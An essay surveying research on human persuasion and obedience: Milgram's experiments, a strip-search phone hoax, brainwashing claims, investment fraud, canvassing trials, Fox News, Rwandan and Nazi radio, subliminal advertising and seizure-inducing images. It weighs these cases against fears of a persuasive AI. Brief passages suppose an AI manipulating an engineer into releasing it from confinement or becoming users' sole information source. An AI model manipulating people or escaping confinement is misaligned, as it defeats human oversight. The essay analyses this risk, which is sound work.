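Between August 1961 and May 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram paid volunteers $4.50 each to take part in what he said was a study of memory. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the best-known version. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter, also an actor, strapped the learner into a chair, then sat the volunteer in the next room at a machine with thirty switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The volunteer had to shock the learner for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake, but recordings of the learner's reactions came through the wall. At 150 volts the learner said his heart was bothering him, at 300 he refused to go on, and after 345 he fell silent. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter used set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have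 no other choice, you must go on".

Of 40 volunteers, 26 went to 450 volts, as did 25 of 40 in a very similar version without the heart trouble. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that this was about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted after reading the plan. Even experts can be badly wrong about what a situation will get people to do.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to the 450-volt switch, and found that 323 of 740 people (43.6%) did so. The rate varied greatly between versions.

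| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the volunteer read the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The learner had heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The learner cried out but did not mention his heart | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner had heart trouble, and the study took place in a dingy office instead of at Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
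| The experimenter left, and recorded instructions took his place | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left after telling the volunteer to carry on | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
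| The volunteer chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The version in which volunteers chose the shock level can serve as a control group. Only one person in forty went to the highest level without instructions, so very few of them wanted to hurt the man. When told to, 62.5% did so, which gives a persuasion rate of (0.625 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025), or about 62%. Few measured attempts to persuade people to do something so serious have had a higher rate.

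But much of this influence depended on the experimenter being in the room. One explanation is that people found it hard to defy him to his face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that divides the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 55% of participants went to the end when it did, compared with 11% when it did not. A text-only persuader would probably have less of this advantage, since closing a window on a screen is easier than walking out on someone in person.

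The experimenter also put more pressure on volunteers than the published script suggests. In the early versions he gave up after the fourth set reply, but Russell notes that the experimenter was improvising by the version with female volunteers, and he told one woman to continue 26 times.

Milgram had also adjusted the procedure to increase obedience. By Russell's account, he wanted his first official experiment to "create the strongest obedience situation". In a pilot run by his students, 60% of volunteers went to the end, and he noticed that some looked away from the learner, whom they could see through a screen. He put up a solid wall. In a later pilot, with the learner out of sight and silent, nearly everyone went to the end. Milgram then had the learner kick the wall, to lower the rate enough to compare versions of the experiment. Trial and error on new volunteers had raised the rate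 from 60% to nearly 100% in about eight months, though partly by making the act feel less harmful.

### Did they believe it, and would people still do it?

Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a version that stopped at 150 volts, and FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, describes its obedience rates as largely consistent with Milgram's. Grzyb and Dolinski used the same limit in Poland and told people at least three times that they could leave and keep the money. Of forty people in the standard role, 36 pressed all ten switches. Of another forty who had first taught the learner the material, 31 did. The difference could be due to chance. These experiments show that most people will still obey up to 150 volts, but the experiments end before the learner's worst screams.

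Critics have long doubted that Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Orne and a colleague argued in 1968 that the volunteers trusted Yale, much as the students in Sydney had trusted Orne about the acid. Milgram replied that 80.1% had later said they fully believed the shocks were real or thought they probably were. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks stopped at a lower average shock level than people who had doubts. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter had recorded straight after the sessions, and The Psychologist reports that most of the volunteers doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed.

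Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reach the opposite conclusion in the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that obedient and disobedient volunteers reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people would get so upset over shocks they knew were fake.

Many volunteers were probably unsure. Russell argues that this is enough, because someone who suspects a trick but can't see through the wall is still risking another man's safety. One volunteer, whose friend was in the chair, told the experimenter he didn't believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just carry on, he answered, "I can't take that chance."

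The doubts make the experiments weaker evidence that people will knowingly torture a stranger. But they are less comforting about manipulation, because a manipulator can convince people that no one will be hurt. A confined AI still gets out if an engineer releases it only because he is sure that someone must have built a second safeguard.

Recordings of Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that the volunteers didn't obey out of devotion to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recordings. No obedient volunteer followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke it in 48% of their shock sequences, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. People who eventually quit had broken it in only 31% of theirs. The obedient volunteers sound as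 if they were rushing to get the experiment over with, though the tapes can't show what they were thinking.

### A voice on the telephone

Between 1994 and 2004, a man posing as a police officer called American fast-food restaurants and talked staff into strip-searching colleagues. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, who had answered an advertisement and gone to a laboratory, the restaurant managers had only picked up the phone. *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 2009) records that he succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone.

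The case before the court began just before five o'clock on 9 April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that an employee had stolen a purse. The assistant manager thought the caller's description fitted an eighteen-year-old employee. The young woman could either be searched in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station, and she chose the office. On the caller's instructions, the assistant manager had her undress bit by bit, then took away her clothes and phone.

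The caller next asked for a man to watch the young woman. A cook came in, talked to the caller for several minutes, told the assistant manager in strong language that this was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then asked the assistant manager whether she was married. She was engaged, so he had her send for her fiancé, who stayed with the young woman for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted her on the caller's orders. The young woman objected throughout and asked to leave. The hoax ended only when a maintenance worker took the phone and, with several others, realised the caller was a fraud. The fiancé went to prison. A jury acquitted the man charged with making the call.

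The caller used only his voice, and nobody he spoke to had agreed to take part in anything. The experts in the case all attributed his success to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority. But two of the men who took the phone that evening refused, so the instinct is far from universal. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, the caller would ring dozens of restaurants until somebody believed him, which would mean he failed with well over nine managers in ten.

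This is strong evidence for the weak reading but little evidence for or against the middle one. A persuader who succeeds with one person in forty is dangerous when any of several hundred people can do the damage, but he is much less likely to succeed when only three can. The court also found good evidence that a warning or training would have prevented the hoax from working repeatedly. McDonald's lawyers had known about the calls and had warned nobody.

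### Prison camps and weekend workshops

The Chinese army held American prisoners for up to three years during the Korean War and tried to change their politics. When some prisoners made false confessions or praised communism, many Americans concluded that the captors had found a scientific way to take over minds, which they called brainwashing.

The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, described more familiar methods. The captors separated officers from their men, held back cheerful letters from home, rewarded informers, and began with demands so small that refusing them seemed silly. Biderman and Zimmer (1961), in *The Manipulation of Human Behavior*, a study funded largely by the US Air Force, likewise complained that writers were giving technical names to traditional practices.

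The captors could also use hunger, cold and threats, so their results overstate what persuasion alone can do. Even so, only 21 Americans chose to stay when the war ended, while about 4,400 went home. Far more had collaborated at some point, such as by signing petitions or making broadcasts. The captors were much better at getting prisoners to collaborate in the camps than at giving them beliefs that lasted outside.

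Officials at the time argued about whether "every man has his breaking point", which is the middle reading with force added. Biderman and Zimmer doubted that science could settle it, because when a prisoner held out, one side credited an unconquerable will and the other blamed the interrogator's technique. They also pointed out that people are often useful to one another because they show initiative and make choices, so total control would destroy much of what the controller wanted. An AI that needed an engineer to do skilled work would face the same problem, because an engineer it had broken would do the work poorly.

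In the 1970s people began to say that new religious movements were brainwashing the young. Many meant the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, which invited recruits to residential workshops where members gave them lectures and constant attention. In her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker reported that roughly 90% of the about one thousand people who attended these workshops in the London area in 1979 did not join. Most of those who did join had left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than fifty of the thousand were still members.

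These thousand people had already been interested enough to give up a weekend, so members must have recruited only a tiny fraction of everyone they approached in the street. Barker also found that the people who seemed most suggestible tended either not to join or to leave quickly. She thought that recruits stayed when the church offered what they were already looking for.

### Fraud that takes weeks

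Swindlers get large sums of money from people without using force. A typical investment fraud starts with a text message that seems to have gone to the wrong number, or with a match on a dating site. The stranger is friendly and asks for nothing. After some weeks of daily messages, the stranger mentions making money in cryptocurrency and offers to explain how. The victim puts a few hundred dollars into a website that the swindlers control, watches the balance rise, and may be able to withdraw some of it. The victim then deposits much more. When the victim tries to cash out, the swindlers demand a tax or a fee first. Romance fraud works similarly, but the victim is asked to pay for a medical emergency or a plane ticket instead of an investment.

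The FBI recorded losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, and another $929 million to romance and similar confidence frauds. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI received about 453,000 complaints of online fraud of every kind, with losses above $17.7 billion. The average loss was about $39,000 per complaint, although a few huge losses probably account for much of that. Many victims never report the fraud, so the true total is higher.

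These sums do not measure how persuasive swindlers are, because nobody knows how many people they approach. In 2019 researchers from the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the Better Business Bureau and Stanford surveyed about 1,400 people who had reported scams to the Bureau. About 47% had ignored the approach, 30% had engaged but kept their money, and 23% had lost money. The last figure must be far too high for the general public, since people rarely report a message they delete at once. Those who lost money were more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with.

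Swindlers look for people who are easy to fool. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many of them say they are from Nigeria when the trick is so well known. He argued that sending emails takes almost no effort, but dealing with each reply takes hours, so an absurd story helps by driving away people who would have become suspicious later. This strategy makes sense only when labour is scarce. If the conversations took no work either, a swindler could spend months on the sceptics too, and nobody has good figures on how many of them would give in.

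### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Most of these persuaders lied. Honest persuasion can also have lasting effects, though smaller ones. The best-known field trial is *Durably reducing transphobia*, published in 2016 by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They had reason to be careful with their data, because they had earlier helped to show that the data in a celebrated study of similar doorstep conversations were invented.

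In one experiment, 56 canvassers visited the homes of 501 voters in South Florida. They talked about recycling at some homes, chosen at random, and spent about ten minutes talking about transgender people at the rest. In the conversations about transgender people, they asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to consider whether this helped them understand a transgender person's experience. Later surveys, presented as unrelated to the visit, found that these conversations had reduced prejudice against transgender people. The reduction was larger than the fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012, and it was still there three months later.

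That is a remarkable effect for ten minutes with a stranger, but the 501 people in the study were those who had filled in a survey and then opened the door, out of some 68,000 the researchers had written to. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three larger trials of the method, covering nearly 7,000 voters. In the first, on immigration, the effect lasted at least four months but was only 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to move a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The conversations had no effect when the canvassers gave only arguments, without the exchange of personal stories.

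The trials measured people's answers to a survey, and nobody gave up their savings or broke the law. The trials are a fair benchmark for how much a skilled, well-meaning stranger can change an average person's opinions in one visit. Milgram's experimenter had a much larger effect on what people did in an hour.

### What persuaders need besides words

Most of the persuaders who got people to do serious harm had them commit gradually. Milgram had participants raise the shock by 15 volts at a time, the caller had clothes removed one by one, and investment swindlers start with a small deposit. A person who has gone along with nine steps has no obvious reason to refuse the tenth, and stopping would mean admitting that the earlier steps were wrong.

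They also kept other opinions out. Obedience in Milgram's laboratory fell to 10% when two other people refused, and the hoax in Kentucky collapsed once several employees discussed it with each other. A lone dissenter is a less reliable defence. In Burger's replication, people who saw one other person refuse obeyed as often as the rest, and the cook's protest did not stop the assistant manager. Fernández Aguado argues that trust in the other person is a large part of what makes anyone suggestible, and a target who hears from only one person has little to test that trust against.

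Selection and time have less consistent effects. The caller and the swindlers looked for people who would fall for it. Milgram took whoever answered his advertisement and most of them still obeyed, but he controlled the room and asked for something that seemed to have a respectable purpose. Time helps a swindler build trust, but the captors in Korea had years with their prisoners and converted almost none of them. So extra time doesn't wear everyone down, at least when people know the persuader is their enemy.

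### Do charismatic leaders owe their power to skill?

Famous leaders look like an exception to this. The LessWrong ladder gives them their own level because they seem to give people wholly new goals by force of personality. The sceptical view is that they owed their influence to being in the right place at the right time.

Adolf Hitler's career supports the sceptics up to a point. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler led it throughout and was already an accomplished speaker in 1928, but by 1932 Germany had fallen into a depression that left about six million people out of work. In 2018 the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared places where Hitler had spoken with similar places where he had not, across five national elections. His appearances made almost no difference to the vote, except in the presidential run-off of 1932, after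 a very short and one-sided campaign. UnHerd reports that the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are not gullible, also concluded that Hitler's speeches did not win over most people.

A comparison between towns would miss some of Hitler's influence, because newspapers carried his message to towns he never visited. It would also miss whatever he achieved in private with party rivals, donors and the politicians who made him chancellor. And plenty of other agitators lived through the same depression without coming to power. Most likely, the crisis made millions of people want drastic change, and Hitler was unusually good at getting them to want it from him. If so, the third level of the ladder gives little support to the idea that talk alone can give a contented person new goals.

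But a persuader can sometimes invent the situation too. Milgram's experimenter was an actor, and the man on the telephone was not a police officer. Their authority depended on people believing them, which worked until somebody checked.

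## How much do propaganda and advertising change minds?

The hoax caller and the swindlers worked on one person at a time, while governments, political parties and companies try to persuade millions at once. In most of the careful studies, these mass messages changed few minds or none, although many people assume that they work. The exceptions, which include part of a genocide, depended on who was listening and what else they could hear. If a broadcast or an advertisement could win over a large share of its audience, an AI that wrote better ones would have great power over the public without holding any conversations.

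### Separating the message from its audience

In 2003 pollsters asked Americans whether US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The forces had found none, but 33% of Fox News viewers said they had, compared with 22% of the whole sample. The channel may not have caused the difference, because viewers choose their channels, and people who already supported the war may have chosen this one. Similarly, in 2000, 37.5% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, against 26.2% of everyone else. It is impossible to tell from a single survey whether the channel turned viewers into Republicans or attracted people who already were.

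The best solution is to choose at random who gets the message, as campaigns can do with leaflets. Nobody can do this with a national broadcaster, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which chance factors such as hills or cable contracts determine who can receive the broadcasts. They compare everyone in places with reception to everyone in places without it, whether or not they tuned in. Keen listeners no longer distort the result, because places without reception also have people who would have listened keenly.

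### Fox News arrives on cable

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996 and had to get local cable companies to carry it. Some signed up earlier than others, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. In *The Fox News Effect*, the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. They tested whether the Republican share of the presidential vote changed more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox News had arrived than in towns where it hadn't.

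Fox News added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the Republican share of the vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign that cable companies had favoured towns that were already moving to the right. Between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed, the towns that had it by 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than other towns.

Most people in these towns never watched Fox News, so its effect on those who did was larger than its effect on the towns as a whole. In the more cautious of the two main estimates, the channel's arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 percentage points and the share of residents who had watched it in the past week by 12.7 points. Dividing the first figure by the second, with a small correction for turnout and for viewers who were already voting Republican, gives a persuasion rate of about 3%. The other estimate gives 8%. If only people who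 watched for at least a full half hour count as viewers, the audience shrinks and the rates rise to between 11% and 28%.

That is a wide range, and an earlier draft of the same paper had found no effect at all. Still, the pattern looks like persuasion. Republican Senate candidates gained too, even though the channel hardly covered most of them, which suggests that it changed viewers' general outlook. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, and it didn't shrink between 2000 and 2004, though it should have shrunk if viewers were gradually learning to allow for the channel's bias.

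DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated persuasion rates from other studies for comparison. Some of them were as follows.

| Message | What it persuaded people to do | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| A canvasser's visit, New Haven, 1998 | Vote at all | 26% |
| A canvasser's visit, six US cities, 2001 | Vote at all | 12% |
| Phone calls to people aged 18 to 30, two US cities, 2000 | Vote at all | 4.5% |
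| A free subscription to the Washington Post, 2005 | Say they had voted Democratic | 11% |
| One thirty-second political advertisement, watched in a laboratory | Say they would vote for its sponsor | 8% |

The highest rate is for getting people to vote, which many non-voters already think they should do. The newspaper trial shows how hard it can be to know what persuaded people. Other households in the trial got the right-wing Washington Times, and they also reported voting Democratic slightly more than the control group, though this could be chance.

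### A radio station in a genocide

People have made far worse accusations against RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that Hutu hardliners set up in July 1993. In April 1994 the president's plane was shot down, extremists took over the government, and soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians began to kill the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people were dead by the end of July. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. It also made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

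Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, while the next could not. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used software to predict RTLM reception in each village and compared it with the number of residents whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. Villages with better reception had more prosecutions. Reception of another station, which had not called for genocide, made no difference. He attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM. He puts the share at 29% for organised militia violence but only 6.5% for violence by other civilians. These figures include any effect of RTLM's hostile broadcasts in the months before the killing began, since villages with good reception could hear the station from 1993.

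The station's influence on neighbouring villages accounted for about 16,000 of the 22,000 extra perpetrators of militia violence. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person from village to village.

The political scientist Scott Straus thinks many writers have greatly exaggerated the station's power. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said no. None named radio as the main reason. Most commonly, they had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men came and asked them to, and some had been afraid to refuse. Straus also points out that most of the killing took place in April, while the most virulent surviving broadcasts date from mid-May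 onwards. But only four of the 34 transcripts he examined are known to come from the first month, so the timing is weak evidence.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A man whose neighbour recruited him in a bar would truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with it, even if a broadcast had prompted the neighbour to act. In Straus's survey, the people who said radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more likely to have led others. Straus accepts that the station emboldened some hardliners and showed people who was in charge.

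Danning (2018) raises a more technical objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, written while he worked for an American free-speech organisation. He argues that reception at home is a poor guide to who listened, since people carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good. One militiaman spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence, and found that a statistical model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

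Neither point refutes the estimate. If people without reception at home heard the station anyway, comparing villages would tend to understate its effect. And a cause of one tenth of the violence could easily add little to a forecast, because so many other things made some villages more violent than others. But Danning also cites an analysis of the same data, grouped into larger districts, that found no link between reception and killing, so the 10% figure is uncertain.

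RTLM could have influenced people without changing what they thought of Tutsis, by telling those who already hated them that they were free to act and telling the rest what those in power expected. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck later found a similar pattern in peacetime, when she had some Rwandan communities listen for a year to a radio drama about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed their view of how other people behaved and what they approved of.

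### When propaganda backfires

German radio is an unusually informative case because its political slant reversed within a few weeks. From 1929 the governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler's dictatorship, broadcast political news that favoured them and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

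Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. They used records of radio subscriptions to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners. While the Weimar Republic controlled the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places where people could hear it. By the election of March 1933, this effect had reversed. Over the following years, Nazi radio helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

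The effect of Nazi antisemitic radio propaganda depended on what listeners already believed. When the Nazis had complete control of the radio, their broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, traced as far back as medieval pogroms. In places where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts backfired, and people who could hear them were less likely to denounce Jews.

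Broadcasts can also backfire among people they were not meant for. Croats near the border could pick up Serbian state radio. In 2014, Stefano DellaVigna and other economists found that Croatian villages with better reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists, presumably because listeners had heard how the other side talked about them.

### Campaigns and advertisements

Political campaigns can run true experiments because they choose whom to contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 49 field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, visits and advertising in American elections. Kalla and Broockman, who also tested the doorstep conversations about prejudice, ran nine of the 49 themselves. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Replies from rival campaigns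 could not have cancelled out an effect, because the rivals did not know who was in the control group and so could not target only the people who had been contacted.

Campaign contact months before an election did often change people's answers if researchers asked straight afterwards, but the effect faded before election day. The same contact close to the election usually did nothing. Campaigns did have an effect in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't use party labels to pick a side. They could also sometimes win votes in a general election by investing heavily in finding people who were open to persuasion. In one state, a canvassing organisation ran early trials to see which voters responded, then concentrated on similar voters. Kalla and Broockman report that this brought in 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and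 intuition.

In 2020, Alexander Coppock and two colleagues published the results of 59 experiments on television advertising, run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched either real campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial. On average, the campaign advertisements changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effects were similarly small for attacks and praise, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Political advertisements on social media also seem to have little effect. Before the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta removed them for six weeks from the feeds of more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. This made almost no difference to the users' opinions of the candidates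 or to whether they voted.

Companies get modest results too. In 2021 three economists studied television advertising for 288 American consumer brands and found that brands typically sold only about 0.1% more when they advertised 10% more. The audience problem can mislead advertisers as easily as political scientists. eBay used to pay search engines to show its advertisements to people who searched for its name, and many of those people clicked and bought something. When eBay experimented with not paying for some of these advertisements, nearly all the same people reached the site through the ordinary search results.

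Several differences may explain why Fox News had an effect when so many campaigns had none. People who liked the channel could watch it every evening for years, whereas a leaflet gets a few seconds of attention. Fox News also gave people coverage they had not been getting, while a campaign in October mostly repeats what voters have already heard. American voters became more loyal to their parties between 2000 and the later campaign experiments. The Fox News estimate may also be too high, since comparing towns that differ by accident is a weaker test than random assignment.

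### Personality profiles and Cambridge Analytica

In these experiments, everyone in the treated group usually got much the same message. Advertisers have long hoped to do better with psychological targeting, which means inferring people's personalities from their data and choosing messages to suit them. In the best-known field tests, published in 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues advertised on Facebook to more than three million people. They used people's "likes" to guess how outgoing they were. Beauty advertisements matched to the viewer's personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones.

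Only 390 of the three million people bought anything, roughly one in eight thousand, so the targeting won very few extra customers. Other researchers pointed out that Facebook's software also selects which users see each advertisement, based on who is likely to respond. The two groups were therefore not truly random, and some of the difference may come from who saw the advertisements.

By then a British political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, was telling clients that it had personality profiles of every American adult. In 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained data from the Facebook accounts of tens of millions of people, most of whom knew nothing about it. The data came from a personality quiz, taken by about 270,000 people, that also collected information about their friends. Because the company had worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016, many people concluded that it had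 manipulated voters into electing him.

Cambridge Analytica did breach people's privacy, but its personality profiles probably did not sway voters. Members of Trump's campaign said that they had not used the profiles. The UK's Information Commissioner seized the company's computers and reported in 2020 that most of its methods were ordinary ones available to anyone in the business. The company's own staff had privately worried that its sales talk greatly exaggerated what it could do. Nobody has produced a controlled test showing that the profiles changed votes.

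Better targeting may make messages more persuasive. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested many political messages in advance and used machine learning to choose the best one for each person. In one study, this was about 70% more persuasive than simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the message that had worked best on average, though the effect was still small. Most of the gain came from one of the two policies they tried, and using several facts about a person to choose the message worked no better than using one.

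### Messages too brief to notice

In September 1957 a market researcher called James Vicary told reporters that he had found a way to advertise to people without their knowledge. He said that over six weeks in a New Jersey cinema he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The story caused a panic, and Britain and Australia banned such advertising on television.

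Vicary never published his data, and a repeat of the test under other researchers' supervision found no effect. In 1962 he admitted he had collected too little data to mean anything. Historians doubt that he ran the study at all. In 1958 the Canadian broadcaster CBC told viewers it would hide a message in a programme, then flashed "telephone now" 352 times, but calls did not go up. When the station asked viewers to guess the message, hundreds wrote in, and almost half of them said they had felt hungry or thirsty.

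In later tests, too, belief in the method often had more effect than the method itself. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave volunteers commercial self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, but secretly swapped the labels on half of them. After about a month, neither kind of tape had improved what its makers said it would, but the volunteers tended to believe that whichever quality the label named had improved.

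Subliminal messages, which people do not consciously perceive, can have small effects in a laboratory. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a brand of iced tea on a screen for about a fortieth of a second, then offered people a choice of drinks. Thirsty people were more likely to pick that brand, but others were not. So the flash could affect which of two equally appealing drinks someone picked a few minutes later, when they were going to pick one anyway. Nobody has shown that such a flash can create a new desire or make people do something that matters.

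### Mercier's case that people are not gullible

Hugo Mercier, the psychologist who doubts that Hitler's speeches won over many people, thinks we should expect results like these. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues from evolution that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If our ancestors had believed whatever they were told, others would have exploited them until they were better off not listening at all. People therefore evolved ways to check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, ask whether the argument makes sense, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. When in doubt, they mostly keep the opinion they had.

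Whether propaganda and advertising change minds seems to depend on what people already believe, whether they pay attention, and whether they trust the source. Nazi radio worked on people who were already antisemitic. Voters in a general election know which party they prefer, and Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day they have also taken in all the information about the candidates that they care to remember. Many people don't pay attention. When two economists gave students in Beijing free software to get around censorship, nearly half never used it, and most of the rest did not look at foreign news. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that Rwandans were suspicious of the state's official station, which had told them little about the civil war, but thought the radio station RTLM was a credible source of news.

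Mercier accepts that many people believe absurd things, but he thinks most of these beliefs have little influence on what people do. In 2016 a rumour spread online that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive in its basement. Large numbers of people said they believed it, but almost none acted as they would if they really thought children were being abused. Some left the restaurant bad reviews. One man who did take the rumour seriously drove there from North Carolina with a rifle and fired it inside while looking for the children.

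That man's case weakens the reassurance about security that people might take from Mercier's argument. Mercier is describing how people usually behave, and a few people could still be very easy to lead. His evolutionary argument is also compatible with Yudkowsky's point that defences evolved against other humans may fail against a new kind of speaker, such as one that has learned to fake the signs of competence and goodwill that people look for.

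### Small averages and closed channels

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and an average of zero can hide people who moved in opposite directions. Most experiments are too small to detect a response that occurs in one person in ten thousand, but a message with that response rate would affect ten thousand people if it reached a hundred million. That may be enough for a persuader who needs only a few people to act, such as a terrorist recruiter.

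The experiments give mixed evidence on how often some groups are much easier to persuade than others. Kalla and Broockman found groups of voters who could be persuaded, but only in some elections and after expensive trials. The advertisements Coppock tested had nearly the same small effect on every kind of person he compared. This result makes it unlikely that a large, easily identified group is highly persuadable, but it is only weak evidence about rare individuals.

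Media with little power over any particular voter can still decide a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News brought the Republicans about 200,000 extra votes nationwide in 2000, when George W. Bush became president by winning Florida by 537 votes.

A more serious objection is that most of these studies took place where people could hear several sides. One more advertisement has little effect on voters who have already seen hundreds, but a source that carries news nobody else will report may have a large effect. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the government controlled every national television channel except NTV, which about a quarter of the population could not receive. Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues found that access to NTV cut the governing party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points, more than ten times the effect of Fox News. A government that silences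 its only critic can therefore gain a similar amount.

Controlling what people hear still has limits. Nazi radio drove some Germans away from its message, and the captors in Korea converted very few prisoners despite controlling their news. Such control seems to work best when people trust the source and do not realise how much it leaves out. A persuasive AI could gain a similar advantage without taking over any broadcaster if its users came to rely on it for most of their information and stopped looking elsewhere.

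## Could images or words bypass a person's judgement?

Propagandists, hypnotists and swindlers all need people to understand the message. But on the strong reading, in which some input would make anyone do anything, a picture or passage might act on the brain before the person can judge it, as the overlong name acted on the computer program. Some inputs do have involuntary effects, and the best-known example is an episode of a children's cartoon.

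### A cartoon that caused seizures

On 16 December 1997 the Japanese network TV Tokyo broadcast an episode of *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed between red and blue about twelve times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 people to hospital, most of them children. Some had had seizures, and about three-quarters of those had never had one before. Others had headaches, nausea or blurred vision. As the news spread, the number of children reporting symptoms rose to about 12,000. In 2001 Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued that most of the later cases came from anxiety rather than the flashing.

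About 4.6 million households had been watching, so roughly one household in 7,000 had someone taken to hospital. About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or bold patterns can set off a seizure. It is several times more common in older children and teenagers. Flashing is most dangerous at 15 to 25 flashes a second, and broadcasting rules in Britain and Japan now generally allow no more than three a second.

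At least one person has used this weakness deliberately. In 2016, someone who knew that the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald had epilepsy sent him a flashing image on Twitter, with a message saying that he deserved a seizure, and Eichenwald had one.

Flashing images that trigger seizures come closer than anything else to a software exploit for humans, but causing a seizure is far easier than causing a chosen action. In a seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire in step. Flashing light repeatedly stimulates much of the visual part of the brain at once, and in a susceptible person the rhythm spreads. An attacker doesn't need to know what any particular neuron does. To make someone walk to a keyboard and type a password, the attacker would need millions of neurons to fire in different patterns and in the right order, using the person's own memory of the password and correcting the movement along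 the way. Similarly, crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it.

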